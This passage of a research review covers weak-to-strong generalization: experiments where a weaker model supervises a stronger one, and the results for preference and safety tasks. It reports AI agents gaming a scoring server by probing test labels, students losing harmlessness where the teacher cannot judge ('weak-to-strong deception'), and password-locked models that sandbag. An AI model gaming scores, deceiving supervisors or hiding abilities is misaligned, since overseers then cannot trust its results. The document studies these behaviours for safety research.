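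Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks, but the researchers could find that moment only by using the correct labels. When they used the teacher's labels to decide when to stop on the language tasks, PGR rose by only about 5 points. Students trained with the confidence loss had less to gain from stopping at the best moment.

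Agreement between student and teacher is another sign of imitation. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 80%, the student must be repeating the teacher's errors on at least 10% of questions. In plain training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. But larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less than smaller ones did, even with more capacity to learn them. This is consistent with the theoretical idea that a student drops errors that do not fit how it represents the examples.

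Burns and colleagues built artificial teachers to test how much the kind of error matters. In one test, teacher and student were both simple classifiers on top of the same model, but the teacher could use only some of the features available to the student. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher's rule exactly, and it improved on the teacher very little. In another test, the teacher was equally accurate but its errors were random, and the student did much better than the teacher.

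They also made imitation as easy as possible for language models by adding the teacher's answer to the end of every question, as an opinion. Compared with the original tasks, average PGR fell from roughly 0.2 to 0.002 in plain training, and from roughly 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The student's knowledge was unchanged, but the weak labels no longer drew it out. This is worrying for human supervision, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing may easily predict human errors.

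A student may also learn more from weak labels than its answers show. The researchers used correct labels to train a linear classifier to read answers from the student's internal state. On the base model, this classifier was right 72% of the time on average. After the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels, it was right 78% of the time, so the weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from inside the model. The 78% was also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the student's own answers, though below the 82% reached by fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels.

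### Open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 (half a billion parameters) as the teacher and Llama 3 (eight billion) as the student. Four of the 25 language datasets were so easy that all the models had nearly perfect scores. The student beat its teacher on each of the other 21.

The confidence loss produced much weaker results here. It did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the average improvement could well be due to chance. This is consistent with the 2023 result, because EleutherAI estimates that its two models fall in the range of sizes where the loss had made little difference for OpenAI's models too.

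Other changes mostly failed. The group used the trained student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but two rounds of this did not consistently improve results. It also fitted simple classifiers to the student's internal state and used them to discard or replace suspicious labels, which usually did worse than leaving the labels alone. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, when training on correct labels still gives better results, the model must be learning something new from them.

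The "strong" student in these experiments may start out no better at the task than its teacher, because the teacher has already been fine-tuned on correct labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which studies twelve pairs of open models, begins with the puzzle of how a student that scores 60% can learn from a teacher that scores 70% and end at 75%. It looks to complementary knowledge for an explanation, since each model has some knowledge that the other lacks and training can combine the two.

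Later methods try to separate good labels from bad ones. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that simply removing wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, leaving the student poorly prepared for hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and some models reached a PGR of 100% on two mathematics benchmarks. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses internal activations to learn when to trust a weak label. It describes the gap between weakly supervised students and models trained on correct labels as persistent, which fairly summarises the results up to that point.

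### A search by AI agents

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents looked for better training methods. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was to decide which of two chat replies was better. Some test questions came from the same sources as the training data, and others came from different benchmarks.

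Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. One method trained the student on all the weak labels, and another trained it only on the confident ones. A third relied on the student's own judgements, and the last trained the student to write critiques that would help the teacher judge. The best result was a PGR of 0.23.

The researchers then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment but shared findings and code with the others. The agents never received the correct labels. They submitted predictions to a server, which returned a PGR score. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

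Each agent had a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. In a comparison without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and, Anthropic reports, reached almost three times the human baseline.

One method, EM Posterior, estimates how much to trust the teacher on each example and corrects the labels accordingly. It had a PGR of 0.78.

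1. The untrained student compares the two replies several times, with different wordings of the question and with the replies in both orders. Its average preference serves as a first estimate of the correct answer, and the variation shows how stable that preference is.
2. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, depending on such things as the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees. It has no correct labels to check against, so it looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's labels most probable given the student's preferences.
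3. It combines the student's preference with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The result is a corrected label.
4. The student trains on the corrected labels. Its improved predictions then help to re-estimate the teacher's error rates and correct the labels again. This happens twice.

Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the probability that A is better becomes

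$$
\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6}\approx0.73
$$

The corrected label therefore still favours A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.31, and the corrected label favours B. The student's first preference can thus outweigh the label from an unreliable teacher, but not from a reliable one. The method depends on the student's first preferences being informative, and it has no obvious way to detect errors that the teacher and student share.

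A method with a PGR of 0.93 also relied heavily on what the student had already learned. It searched the student's internal state for a signal that gave consistent answers when the two replies were swapped, then gave more weight to the teacher's labels that agreed with it.

### How well the discovered methods transfer

The researchers took two of the methods found on chat data and applied them to two new tasks, checking answers to mathematics problems and checking computer code. They could adjust numerical settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on the student's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

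These transfer results are better evidence than the original 0.97, because the agents could submit predictions without limit and keep whatever happened to score well on the test set. Agents trained the same model from many random starting points, selected the best and used it to train the next. They also changed the answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

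On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs against tests of their own to see which ones worked. They also grouped programs by the model that had probably written them, since some models wrote more correct code than others. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. The ones that exploited patterns in the data worked even on test questions meant to be unfamiliar. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the task.

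Detection was possible partly because the task had known answers and a single score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research has neither. They point out that training agents to produce research that looks correct tends to leave the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. PGR gave Anthropic's agents a clear target, but someone still has to judge whether a high PGR on chat data is much evidence about how well a more capable model can be supervised.

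The researchers also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training systems and data on which replies people found helpful. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The student's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited these preferences badly, because they asked the model to choose A or B in a single word without reasoning first.

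Anthropic describes the method it tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. But the full report identifies the method as EM Posterior, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the best. The test therefore failed for one method and one simple way of asking for preferences. It is still the only reported test on a production model, and it gives no evidence that the near-perfect result would carry over.

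Automated research can produce methods that work on larger models, at least for a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and excessive agreement with the user. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original model. However, the faults were already well described, and the experiment did not measure how much a weak teacher can elicit.

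### Why preference data matter for safety training

Of these tasks, judging which reply is better is closest to how developers train safety behaviours, because RLHF trains an assistant on a reward model's judgements of its replies. A student that recovers only 10% of the gap on this task will make many of the weak supervisor's mistakes, such as preferring a fluent harmful answer to a brief refusal. An assistant trained on that student's scores may then learn the same mistakes.

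It is unclear why preferences are so hard to learn from a weak teacher, and Burns and colleagues leave the question open. The student does better when it reads the conversations first, which suggests that the relevant concept is not prominent enough in the base model. Sonnet 4's weak preferences suggest the same. But most of the methods that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand also had PGRs of only about 0.2 on mathematics and code, so preferences were not unusually hard to learn for that pair of models.

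More recent results include much higher PGRs, but they do not show that a weak teacher can supply good preference judgements to a far more capable student. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. When a Llama model with one billion parameters taught one with eight billion, plain training on the harmlessness datasets gave PGRs of 123%, 146% and 56%. The reported gains imply that there was little gap to recover, since the ceiling was only about 2 to 3.5 percentage points above the teacher. With a pair of Qwen models, one student reached a PGR of about 1,000% by improving on its teacher by 0.82 points.

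Le and colleagues focused mainly on distribution shift. They trained teacher and student on one dataset and tested them on another that dealt with the same broad quality but had different prompts, reply styles and labelling rules. On unfamiliar harmlessness datasets, students from plain training were never worse than their teachers, but at most 2.65 points better. Across the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, these students averaged 6.4 points below the strong ceiling on unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those points to weak supervision. Most of the shortfall would have remained with correct labels, because preferences learnt from one dataset do not transfer well to another.

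Reward models trained in the usual way have similar trouble. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether 24 of them could adapt to different preferences in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The best chose the right response only 49% of the time. Better weak-to-strong methods would not remove this problem, since it arises even without a weak teacher.

To improve transfer, Le and colleagues added a penalty for moving the student's internal representations too far from those of the pretrained model. In one test, a Llama student trained on one helpfulness dataset was evaluated on another. It beat its teacher by 1.5 points with plain training, 3.8 points when training was stopped early, and 8.2 points with the penalty. Even with the penalty, one Qwen student remained 2.6 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset. Still, the results suggest that weak supervision fails to draw out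 some of the student's knowledge because fine-tuning has damaged it.

Accuracy may also understate the harm a flawed reward model can do. Reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards replies that score highly, including any that the reward model overrates, so a rare error in the reward model could become a common fault in the assistant. Burns and colleagues did not train an assistant against their reward models, and they list the effect of doing so among their open questions. Le and colleagues used their reward models to choose the best of four replies, a much milder test, and left reinforcement learning for later work.

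## Experiments on safety tasks: what passes from a weak teacher to a stronger student

Preference judgements shape a model's safety indirectly, through a reward model. Some experiments test safety tasks directly, such as spotting a harmful request or continuing a text without abuse. Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) tested both tasks in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, using GPT-1 and GPT-2, early OpenAI language models that are tiny by current standards.

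### Recognising a harmful request

GPT-2 small taught the larger GPT-2 medium to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The data contained 6,421 unsafe prompts and 5,047 safe ones. The two benchmarks that supplied the unsafe prompts had too few safe ones, so Ye and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate more.

The teacher scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, which gives

$$
\text{PGR}=\frac{0.750-0.725}{0.863-0.725}=\frac{0.025}{0.138}\approx0.181
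$$

Out of every thousand prompts, the teacher got 275 wrong, the student 250 and the ceiling model 137. The student improved on its teacher, but it kept most of the errors that correct labels would have removed.

Ye and colleagues then trained several teachers on different random samples of the data and combined their labels by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities. The teacher's score rose to 0.731 and the student's to 0.754, but PGR fell to $0.023/0.132\approx0.174$ because the teacher improved more than the student. They describe the improvement as significant, but for the student it amounts to four more correct answers per thousand, and they give no margin of error.

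The small effect of voting fits the theory, since combining teachers cannot remove the errors they share. These teachers were copies of one small model trained on overlapping samples, so they probably shared most of their errors.

The test was not very demanding. A model that called every prompt unsafe would have scored 56% if the test set had the same mix of safe and unsafe prompts as the full dataset. The safe prompts Ye and colleagues print are also very mild, such as a request to describe the cultural significance of music festivals. A classifier could learn to separate these from the unsafe prompts by style or subject, without learning much about harm. Harder cases, such as a parent asking which household chemicals are poisonous, would test judgement better.

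Recognising an unsafe prompt is also different from refusing it. In one example from the paper, the prompt was a request for help building a website that automatically plays adult videos, which the dataset labels as unsafe. The ceiling model apologised and declined. The teacher wrote that it was grateful for its parents, and the student wrote that it didn't need to thank anyone. Neither refused or helped. With models this small, it is hard to tell a missing safety behaviour from an inability to answer the question.

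### Writing less toxic text

For the toxicity task, Ye and colleagues trained their models to continue sentences, using examples with low toxicity. They scored the models' own continuations with Perspective API, an automated tool that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. The teacher's continuations averaged 0.259, the student's 0.222 and the ceiling model's 0.200.

They print a PGR of 0.373 for this result, which their own figures contradict. Lower scores are better here, so the gap between teacher and ceiling is $0.259-0.200=0.059$, and the student closed $0.259-0.222=0.037$ of it:

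$$
\text{PGR}=\frac{0.037}{0.059}\approx0.63
$$

The printed figure, $0.022/0.059$, is the share of the gap that the student left open. The correct value is the share it closed, which is considerably higher than the printed figure and more than three times the PGR for recognising unsafe prompts.

Some of that difference may come from the task. A student can learn to avoid toxic text by picking up a general style, which a weak teacher can demonstrate in every example, whereas spotting a harmful request requires a separate judgement each time. Ye and colleagues also do not give the student's toxicity score before training, so how much the teacher contributed is unclear.

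A text can have a low toxicity score and still make no sense. In one example, the student had to continue a sentence about virtual-reality sickness and drifted into claims about being New York City and a black knight. Its continuation scored 0.455, just under the 0.5 at which Ye and colleagues count a text as toxic. The teacher's continuation scored 0.505, so the student's counts as an improvement even though it is nonsense.

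One legal task was to decide whether a clause in a privacy policy was relevant to a user's question. Although the task concerns privacy, it tests ordinary reading comprehension. The student again did better than its teacher but worse than the ceiling.

### Fairness, robustness and privacy

A developer may care about properties of a model that accuracy does not measure. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether four such properties pass from a weak teacher to a stronger student. In the main experiments, a Pythia model with 14 million parameters taught one with 410 million.

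- **Fairness.** The model predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Unfairness is the difference between the share of men and the share of women that the model predicts to be high earners. If it predicts a high income for 30% of men and 20% of women, the difference is 0.10.
- **Robustness to shifted data.** The model judges whether a film review is positive or negative after someone has rewritten it in an unfamiliar style, for instance with Shakespearean words.
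- **Adversarial robustness.** The model answers questions about texts that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes, for instance by adding typos or swapping in similar words.
- **Privacy.** The model receives the beginning of an email from its training data, taken from the archive of the Enron company. Leakage is the share of the real continuation that the model reproduces.

The researchers add a different form of training for each property. For fairness, they penalise the model when its predictions vary with a person's sex. For shifted data, they add random noise to the model's representation of each word, and for adversarial robustness, they include altered texts in the training data. For privacy, they use differentially private training, which limits how much any single email can change the model and adds noise to each update.

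Pawelczyk and colleagues compared three set-ups, in which neither model, only the teacher, or both models received extra training. They counted a property as passing from teacher to student if the student did better than the teacher and the ceiling model did better still.

| Property | Neither model | Teacher only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Robustness to shifted data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
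| Adversarial robustness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

Robustness rose with model size even without extra training, perhaps because a larger language model can usually read odd or misspelt text better than a smaller one. This result is evidence that a student keeps an ability its teacher lacks, which is different from learning a disposition such as refusal.

The teacher-only set-up is the clearest test of whether a teacher can pass on a property through its labels, because the student gets no other help with that property. On shifted data, the teacher was right 72% of the time and the student 75%. For adversarial robustness, extra training raised the teacher's score from 71% to 78%. The student also improved but stayed below the teacher. A fairer teacher also made the student fairer, but no fairer than the teacher.

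Theory may explain why fairness does not increase from teacher to student. A student drops its teacher's errors when they do not fit the pattern in the rest of the data, but a difference between men and women may be part of that pattern. If men in the census data earn more than $50,000 more often than women do, even a perfectly accurate model will predict high incomes for them more often. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a student to become fairer when it becomes more accurate than its teacher.

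When both models had the extra training, fairness and both kinds of robustness passed from teacher to student. Unfairness fell by up to 3 percentage points, a 60% reduction, and accuracy on the fairness and adversarial tasks fell by no more than 1.5%. But the student in this set-up received the fairness penalty directly, so the improvement need not have come from the teacher. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not include a set-up in which only the student had the extra training, which would have helped separate the two influences.

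A supervisor can calculate the fairness penalty from each person's recorded sex without knowing anyone's true income, so it can use the penalty even when it cannot judge the answers. There is no comparable formula for refusing harmful requests, because someone first has to judge which requests are harmful, and a weak supervisor may get that wrong. The fairness result may therefore not extend to refusals.

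The results for fairness and robustness also held with a student of 6.9 billion parameters. However, when the teacher had 70 million parameters instead of 14 million, adversarial robustness no longer passed to the student, even with extra training for both models. The original success may therefore have depended partly on the teacher being very weak.

Privacy did not pass from the teacher to the student in any set-up. Without extra training, the teacher reproduced 18% of the held-back text and the student 45%. Training the teacher privately lowered its figure to 14%, but the student's figure fell only to 44%. When both were trained privately, the student's figure fell to 26%, still well above its teacher's.

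A teacher cannot pass on privacy, as measured by leakage, because it depends on the student's own training. Researchers test fairness and robustness on new examples, where a student can do well by learning a general rule from its teacher, but they test privacy on the emails that a model trained on. Private training limits how much the teacher retains of its own emails, but it does not protect the different set that the student trains on. Larger models also memorise more, and even the ceiling model leaked more than the teacher.

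### Teachers who label unfamiliar data

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the teacher labels the same kind of data it was trained on. Human supervisors will often have to judge kinds of data they have not seen before. A radiologist may have to read scans from an unfamiliar machine, and a safety reviewer may see a kind of request that did not exist when the guidelines were written.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, imitated this problem by training a teacher on clear photographs and having it label corrupted ones. They used AlexNet as the teacher and a DINO image model as the student, a pairing that Burns and colleagues had also tried. With plain training, the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption tested.

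The student also did no better than its teacher on satellite images from a different period, where the teacher scored 26.2%, the student 25.7% and the ceiling model 59.7%. Plain training had an average PGR of 1.8% across the satellite images, wildlife photographs from new camera sites and tissue slides from new hospitals. On ordinary photographs, with no shift, the PGR calculated from the scores was about 61%.

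Teachers vary more in quality on unfamiliar data, so the proposed remedy, RAVEN, gives the student several teachers and has it learn how much to trust each one.

1. The researchers train several copies of the weak model from different random starting points.
2. The student first trains only on examples that all the teachers label alike. At this stage every teacher has equal weight.
3. The student then trains on all the examples, with a weighted average of the teachers' labels as its target. Training alternates between adjusting the student and adjusting the weights, in both cases to bring the student's answers and the weighted labels closer together.

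Suppose three teachers assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 to an answer. With equal weights, the target is about 0.63. If the weights move to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the target rises to $0.45+0.32+0.02=0.79$. RAVEN starts with equal weights because an untrained student makes poor guesses and could otherwise give the most weight to whichever teacher happened to share them. In most runs, RAVEN gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, although it had no correct labels to identify that teacher.

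On the three image collections, the teachers averaged 45.6% accuracy and the ceiling model 84.1%. (The paper gives 81.2% for the ceiling, which does not match its three separate scores.) Plain training reached 46.8%, a simple average of three teachers 49.7% and RAVEN 51.5%. The paper's claim that RAVEN beats other methods by more than 30% refers to relative gains in PGR. RAVEN's PGR was 16.1%, against 10.4% for the simple average. That is a relative gain of 55%, but accuracy rose by less than two percentage points and most of the gap between teachers and ceiling remained. RAVEN also made little difference when a teacher trained on Indian medical exam questions labelled American ones for a 70-billion-parameter student. Accuracy was 27.6% with plain training and 27.7% with RAVEN, against a ceiling of 36.4%.

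In one test that bears directly on safety training, Jeon and colleagues trained teachers with half a billion parameters on preferences about helpfulness, then had them judge conversations about harmlessness. A student with seven billion parameters learnt from these judgements by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model's replies to match preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4o then judged the replies, and each model's score was the share of comparisons it won.

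Here, plain training raised the student to 61.4%, above the teacher's 59.8% but below the ceiling model's 67.0%, a PGR of 22%. RAVEN raised the student to 64.0% and PGR to 59%. PGRs were similar when the teachers had learnt from harmlessness rather than helpfulness preferences, at 23% for plain training and 53% for RAVEN. This comparison is not quite fair, because students of the helpfulness teachers had three times as many training examples.

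This result is more encouraging than the image results, and it tests what the student wrote, not just how it labelled other text. But a win rate combines every quality that affects the judge's choice. A student could win more comparisons by writing better, and the score alone does not show how often it refused harmful requests.

RAVEN also depends on at least some of its teachers being right. Most of the teachers in these experiments differed only in their random starting points, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the variety of human judgement. If every teacher mislabelled the same kind of harmful request as safe, RAVEN would treat those requests as easy examples and train the student on the wrong labels first.

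### Students who meet unfamiliar preferences

Even if the teacher performs well on its data, the student may later be tested on different data. In the reward-model experiments by Le and colleagues, the data changed only at the final test. One Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 3.1 percentage points on that data, but did no better than its teacher on RAIL, which scores replies on several criteria for responsible AI.

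Such a complete loss was unusual. Across tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, students from plain training still beat their teachers in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar data. In a more elaborate method, SEAM, the strong model writes reasons based on stated principles, and the weak model uses them to choose a label. This method sometimes failed badly. A Qwen student trained this way on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, beat its teacher by 3.4 points on that dataset but fell 8.5 points below it on Anthropic's data, where its accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

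Part of the difficulty is that the datasets differ in what counts as a harmless reply. When Le and colleagues trained the strong Llama model on *correct* labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, it scored 64.9% on Anthropic's data. The same model trained on Anthropic's own labels scored 72.5%.

Reply length is also a superficial clue in the datasets. In the harmlessness datasets, the preferred reply was longer in only 34% to 43% of pairs, compared with 56% to 59% in the helpfulness datasets. A student might learn to favour short replies, perhaps because refusals are often short, which would help more on some datasets than on others. Le and colleagues do not separate this effect from differences in prompts or labelling rules.

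Penalising the student for moving away from the pretrained model's representations worked well in one helpfulness test but had mixed results on harmlessness. For a Llama student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on RAIL, the penalty doubled the student's lead over its teacher from 2.3 to 4.6 points. For a Qwen student trained on Anthropic's data and tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, it reduced the lead from about 2 points to less than 1.

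All these failures come from a mismatch between datasets. A deceptive student, which would behave well only where its supervisor could check, is a separate problem.

### Safe behaviour on new tasks

Agents face a larger shift, because users can give them tasks that never appeared in training. Developers have often found that an agent can do a new task but does not apply the safety precautions it learnt on earlier ones. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that this is partly due to the nature of safety and not only to poor training. In their experiment with language models, the powerful GPT-5.2 taught a Llama model with one billion parameters, so this is not a weak-to-strong study.

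The student learnt to manage customer records in a simulated web browser by imitating GPT-5.2. In one version, GPT-5.2's instructions included safety rules, such as notifying the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. In the other, it had no such rules and just completed the task. The researchers measured how far the student's actions differed from its teacher's on both training tasks and new ones.

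Similar comparisons used a simulated quadcopter, which had to fly to a chosen point, and a simple mathematical control problem. One safe quadcopter teacher avoided danger zones, and another coped with disturbances such as gusts of wind. The experiments use different units, so errors can be compared only within each experiment.

| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
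|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids danger zones | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, copes with disturbances | 0.7 | 194.2 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Control problem | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Control problem | Unsafe | 1.4 | 33.8 |

On the training tasks for customer records, the student imitated both teachers about equally well. On new tasks, its error barely changed with the unsafe teacher but rose by more than half with the safe one.

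A likely reason is that safe behaviour depends on more details of the task. An agent that ignores safety can add a customer or place an order in much the same way, by opening a form, filling it in and saving it. A safe agent also has to work out which entries are personal, which might be invalid and when to involve the user. The answers vary by task, so examples from one task are less informative about the next.

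Slutzky and colleagues make this precise with the Lipschitz constant, which is the most the right behaviour can change per unit of change in the task. Suppose a student knows the right action for two tasks that are 0.1 apart on some scale, and is given a task halfway between them. If the constant is 1, the right action for the new task differs by at most 0.05 from either action it knows. If the constant is 20, the difference can be as large as 1, so the student can infer much less from the actions it knows.

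Their theorem covers the control problem, in which an agent repeatedly adjusts a system and the task specifies which deviations matter most. The unsafe controller is the best one on average, while the safe controller is the best one against the worst possible disturbances. Under certain conditions,

$$
L_{\text{safe}}\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,(2+4\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert)}\;L_{\text{unsafe}}
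$$

Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, $\lVert A\rVert$ measures how strongly the system's state persists from one step to the next, and $\lVert B\rVert$ measures how strongly the agent's actions affect it. $\lVert R^{-1}\rVert$ is larger when actions are penalised less. The factor $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how closely the direction in which the state persists most aligns with the direction in which actions are strongest and least penalised.

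If $\alpha$, $\lVert B\rVert$ and $\lVert R^{-1}\rVert$ are all 1, the fraction is $1/(6\lVert A\rVert)$. For $\lVert A\rVert=0.05$ it is about 3.3, so the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. For $\lVert A\rVert=0.2$ it is about 0.83, so the theorem does not guarantee that the safe controller is more sensitive. But in simulations, Slutzky and colleagues consistently found that the safe controller was more sensitive, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

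The theorem describes a very simple system, and the experiments cover only learning by imitation. The errors measure distance from the teacher rather than harm, so an unnecessary warning would add to an agent's error without endangering anyone. Slutzky and colleagues chose this measure because safety rules change how much reward an agent can earn, which would make comparing rewards misleading.

A strong student might well do better than the small Llama model. The researchers suggest that agents need internal representations that simplify the relationship between a task and its safe execution, and extensive pretraining could plausibly provide some of these, though nobody has tested that here. A weak supervisor would also make errors on the training tasks, presumably more often than GPT-5.2 did. So if supervisors can judge only some of an agent's tasks, its good behaviour on those tasks is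 weak evidence that it will be safe on the others.

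## Experiments in which the teacher or the student is misaligned

The students in the experiments so far had no incentive to behave differently where their teachers could not judge them, but a more capable system might have one. If it pursued a goal that its supervisor disapproved of, it could behave well on everything the supervisor understood and badly elsewhere, and its test results would still look excellent. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call this weak-to-strong deception in *Super(ficial)-alignment* and try to produce a version of it experimentally.

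### Students that fail where the teacher cannot judge

Yang and colleagues give the strong student two conflicting goals. The main goal is harmlessness, which the student learns from a weak teacher's labels. The other goal makes the student give up some harmlessness, and the researchers examine in which cases this happens.

To do this, they sort the test questions by whether each model "knows" the answer. A model counts as knowing it if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right answer a probability of at least 75%. The most worrying losses are on questions that the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't, since the student could have answered correctly there and the teacher could not have noticed the failure. The deception score is the share of losses that fall on these questions:

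$$
\text{DS}=\frac{\text{answers lost on questions only the strong model knows}}{\text{all answers lost}}
$$

An answer is lost if a student trained on harmlessness alone gets it right and the student with two goals gets it wrong. If 200 answers are lost, and 70 of them are on questions that only the strong model knows, the deception score is 70/200, or 0.35.

Yang and colleagues create the conflict in two ways. In the explicit version, training rewards the student for moving further towards the harmful reply whenever it already leans that way. In the implicit version, the student also trains on 4,000 examples about helpfulness. The implicit version is more realistic because developers want models to be both helpful and harmless, and these goals sometimes conflict.

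In the first experiments, reward models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, judged which of two replies was more harmless. Most students still beat their teachers on harmlessness, but all the deception scores were around 0.2 or higher. Some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 model was the teacher. With the other model held fixed, the score was higher for more capable students and lower for better teachers.

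The pattern was the same when students learnt from preferences directly, without a reward model. These students were trained only on which reply the teacher preferred, not on how confident the teacher was. Tests with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters led to the same main conclusions.

The researchers then tried two remedies. They first gave the student only examples that the teacher had labelled both correctly and confidently, in case the teacher's mistakes were revealing the gaps in its knowledge. This did not reduce the deception score. They also tried bootstrapping, with Mistral-7B as the final student and a model of intermediate ability between it and the teacher. This improved accuracy and consistently lowered the score, but much of the problem remained. The intermediate model can probably answer some questions that the first teacher could not, which leaves fewer questions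 that only the final student can answer.

It is less clear that any of these students deceived anyone. Yang and colleagues argue that stronger models are more prone to deception, because the score grew faster than the share of questions that only the strong model knew. A simpler explanation is that the teacher's labels are uncertain or wrong on questions it doesn't know, so they train the student less strongly towards the harmless answer. A competing goal will tend to change those answers first, even if the student has no idea what its teacher knows.

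This could also make the score grow faster, as an invented example shows. Suppose the teacher doesn't know half the questions, and 80% of the losses fall evenly across that half. A weaker student knows 40% of those questions and a stronger one knows 60%. From the weaker student to the stronger, the share of all questions that only the student knows grows by 10 percentage points, from 20% to 30%. The deception score grows by 16 points, from 32% to 48%, even though the stronger student is no more inclined to deceive.

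The simpler explanation also fits the failure of the first remedy. A student trained only on examples the teacher knows gets no harmlessness labels for the others, so its answers to those remain easy to overturn. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in a test without a competing goal, where more capable students also lost more on questions that only they knew. The researchers could not tell whether deception or the teacher's wrong labels caused the loss.

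The result matters even if no student deceived its teacher, because a supervisor who tests a model only on questions they can judge will miss many of its failures.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measure a narrower quantity they call blind-spot deception, the share of the student's errors on which the student is confidently wrong while the teacher is close to undecided. With a margin of 0.1, for example, an error counts if the student scores the better reply below 0.4 and the teacher scores it between 0.4 and 0.6. The measure involves no competing goal, so it describes overconfidence rather than intent.

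Osooli and colleagues tested four combinations of training methods on two preference datasets. The variance of the student's scores had the strongest association with blind-spot deception of the statistics they examined, and they suggest monitoring it as an early warning. The association may be partly automatic, because a confident error requires a score far from 0.5, and such scores tend to raise the variance.

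They also derive a bound that makes fewer assumptions than the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues:

$$
\text{student error}\;\le\;\left(\sqrt{\text{teacher error}}+\sqrt{\text{misfit}}\right)^2
$$

With a teacher error of 0.20 and a misfit of 0.08, the student's error could be as high as 0.53. The misfit theorem guaranteed an error of at most 0.12 plus a small residual for these figures, but only because it assumed that the student could represent the correct rule, at least approximately.

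### Students that hide an ability

A misaligned student could also perform worse than it is able to, which researchers call sandbagging. Weak supervision is meant to elicit what the student knows, so a student that holds back is a hard test of this method. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such students in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training a capable model to do its best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by training the model further without the password. Because they knew how well the model performed with the password, they could measure how much of that ability each method recovered.

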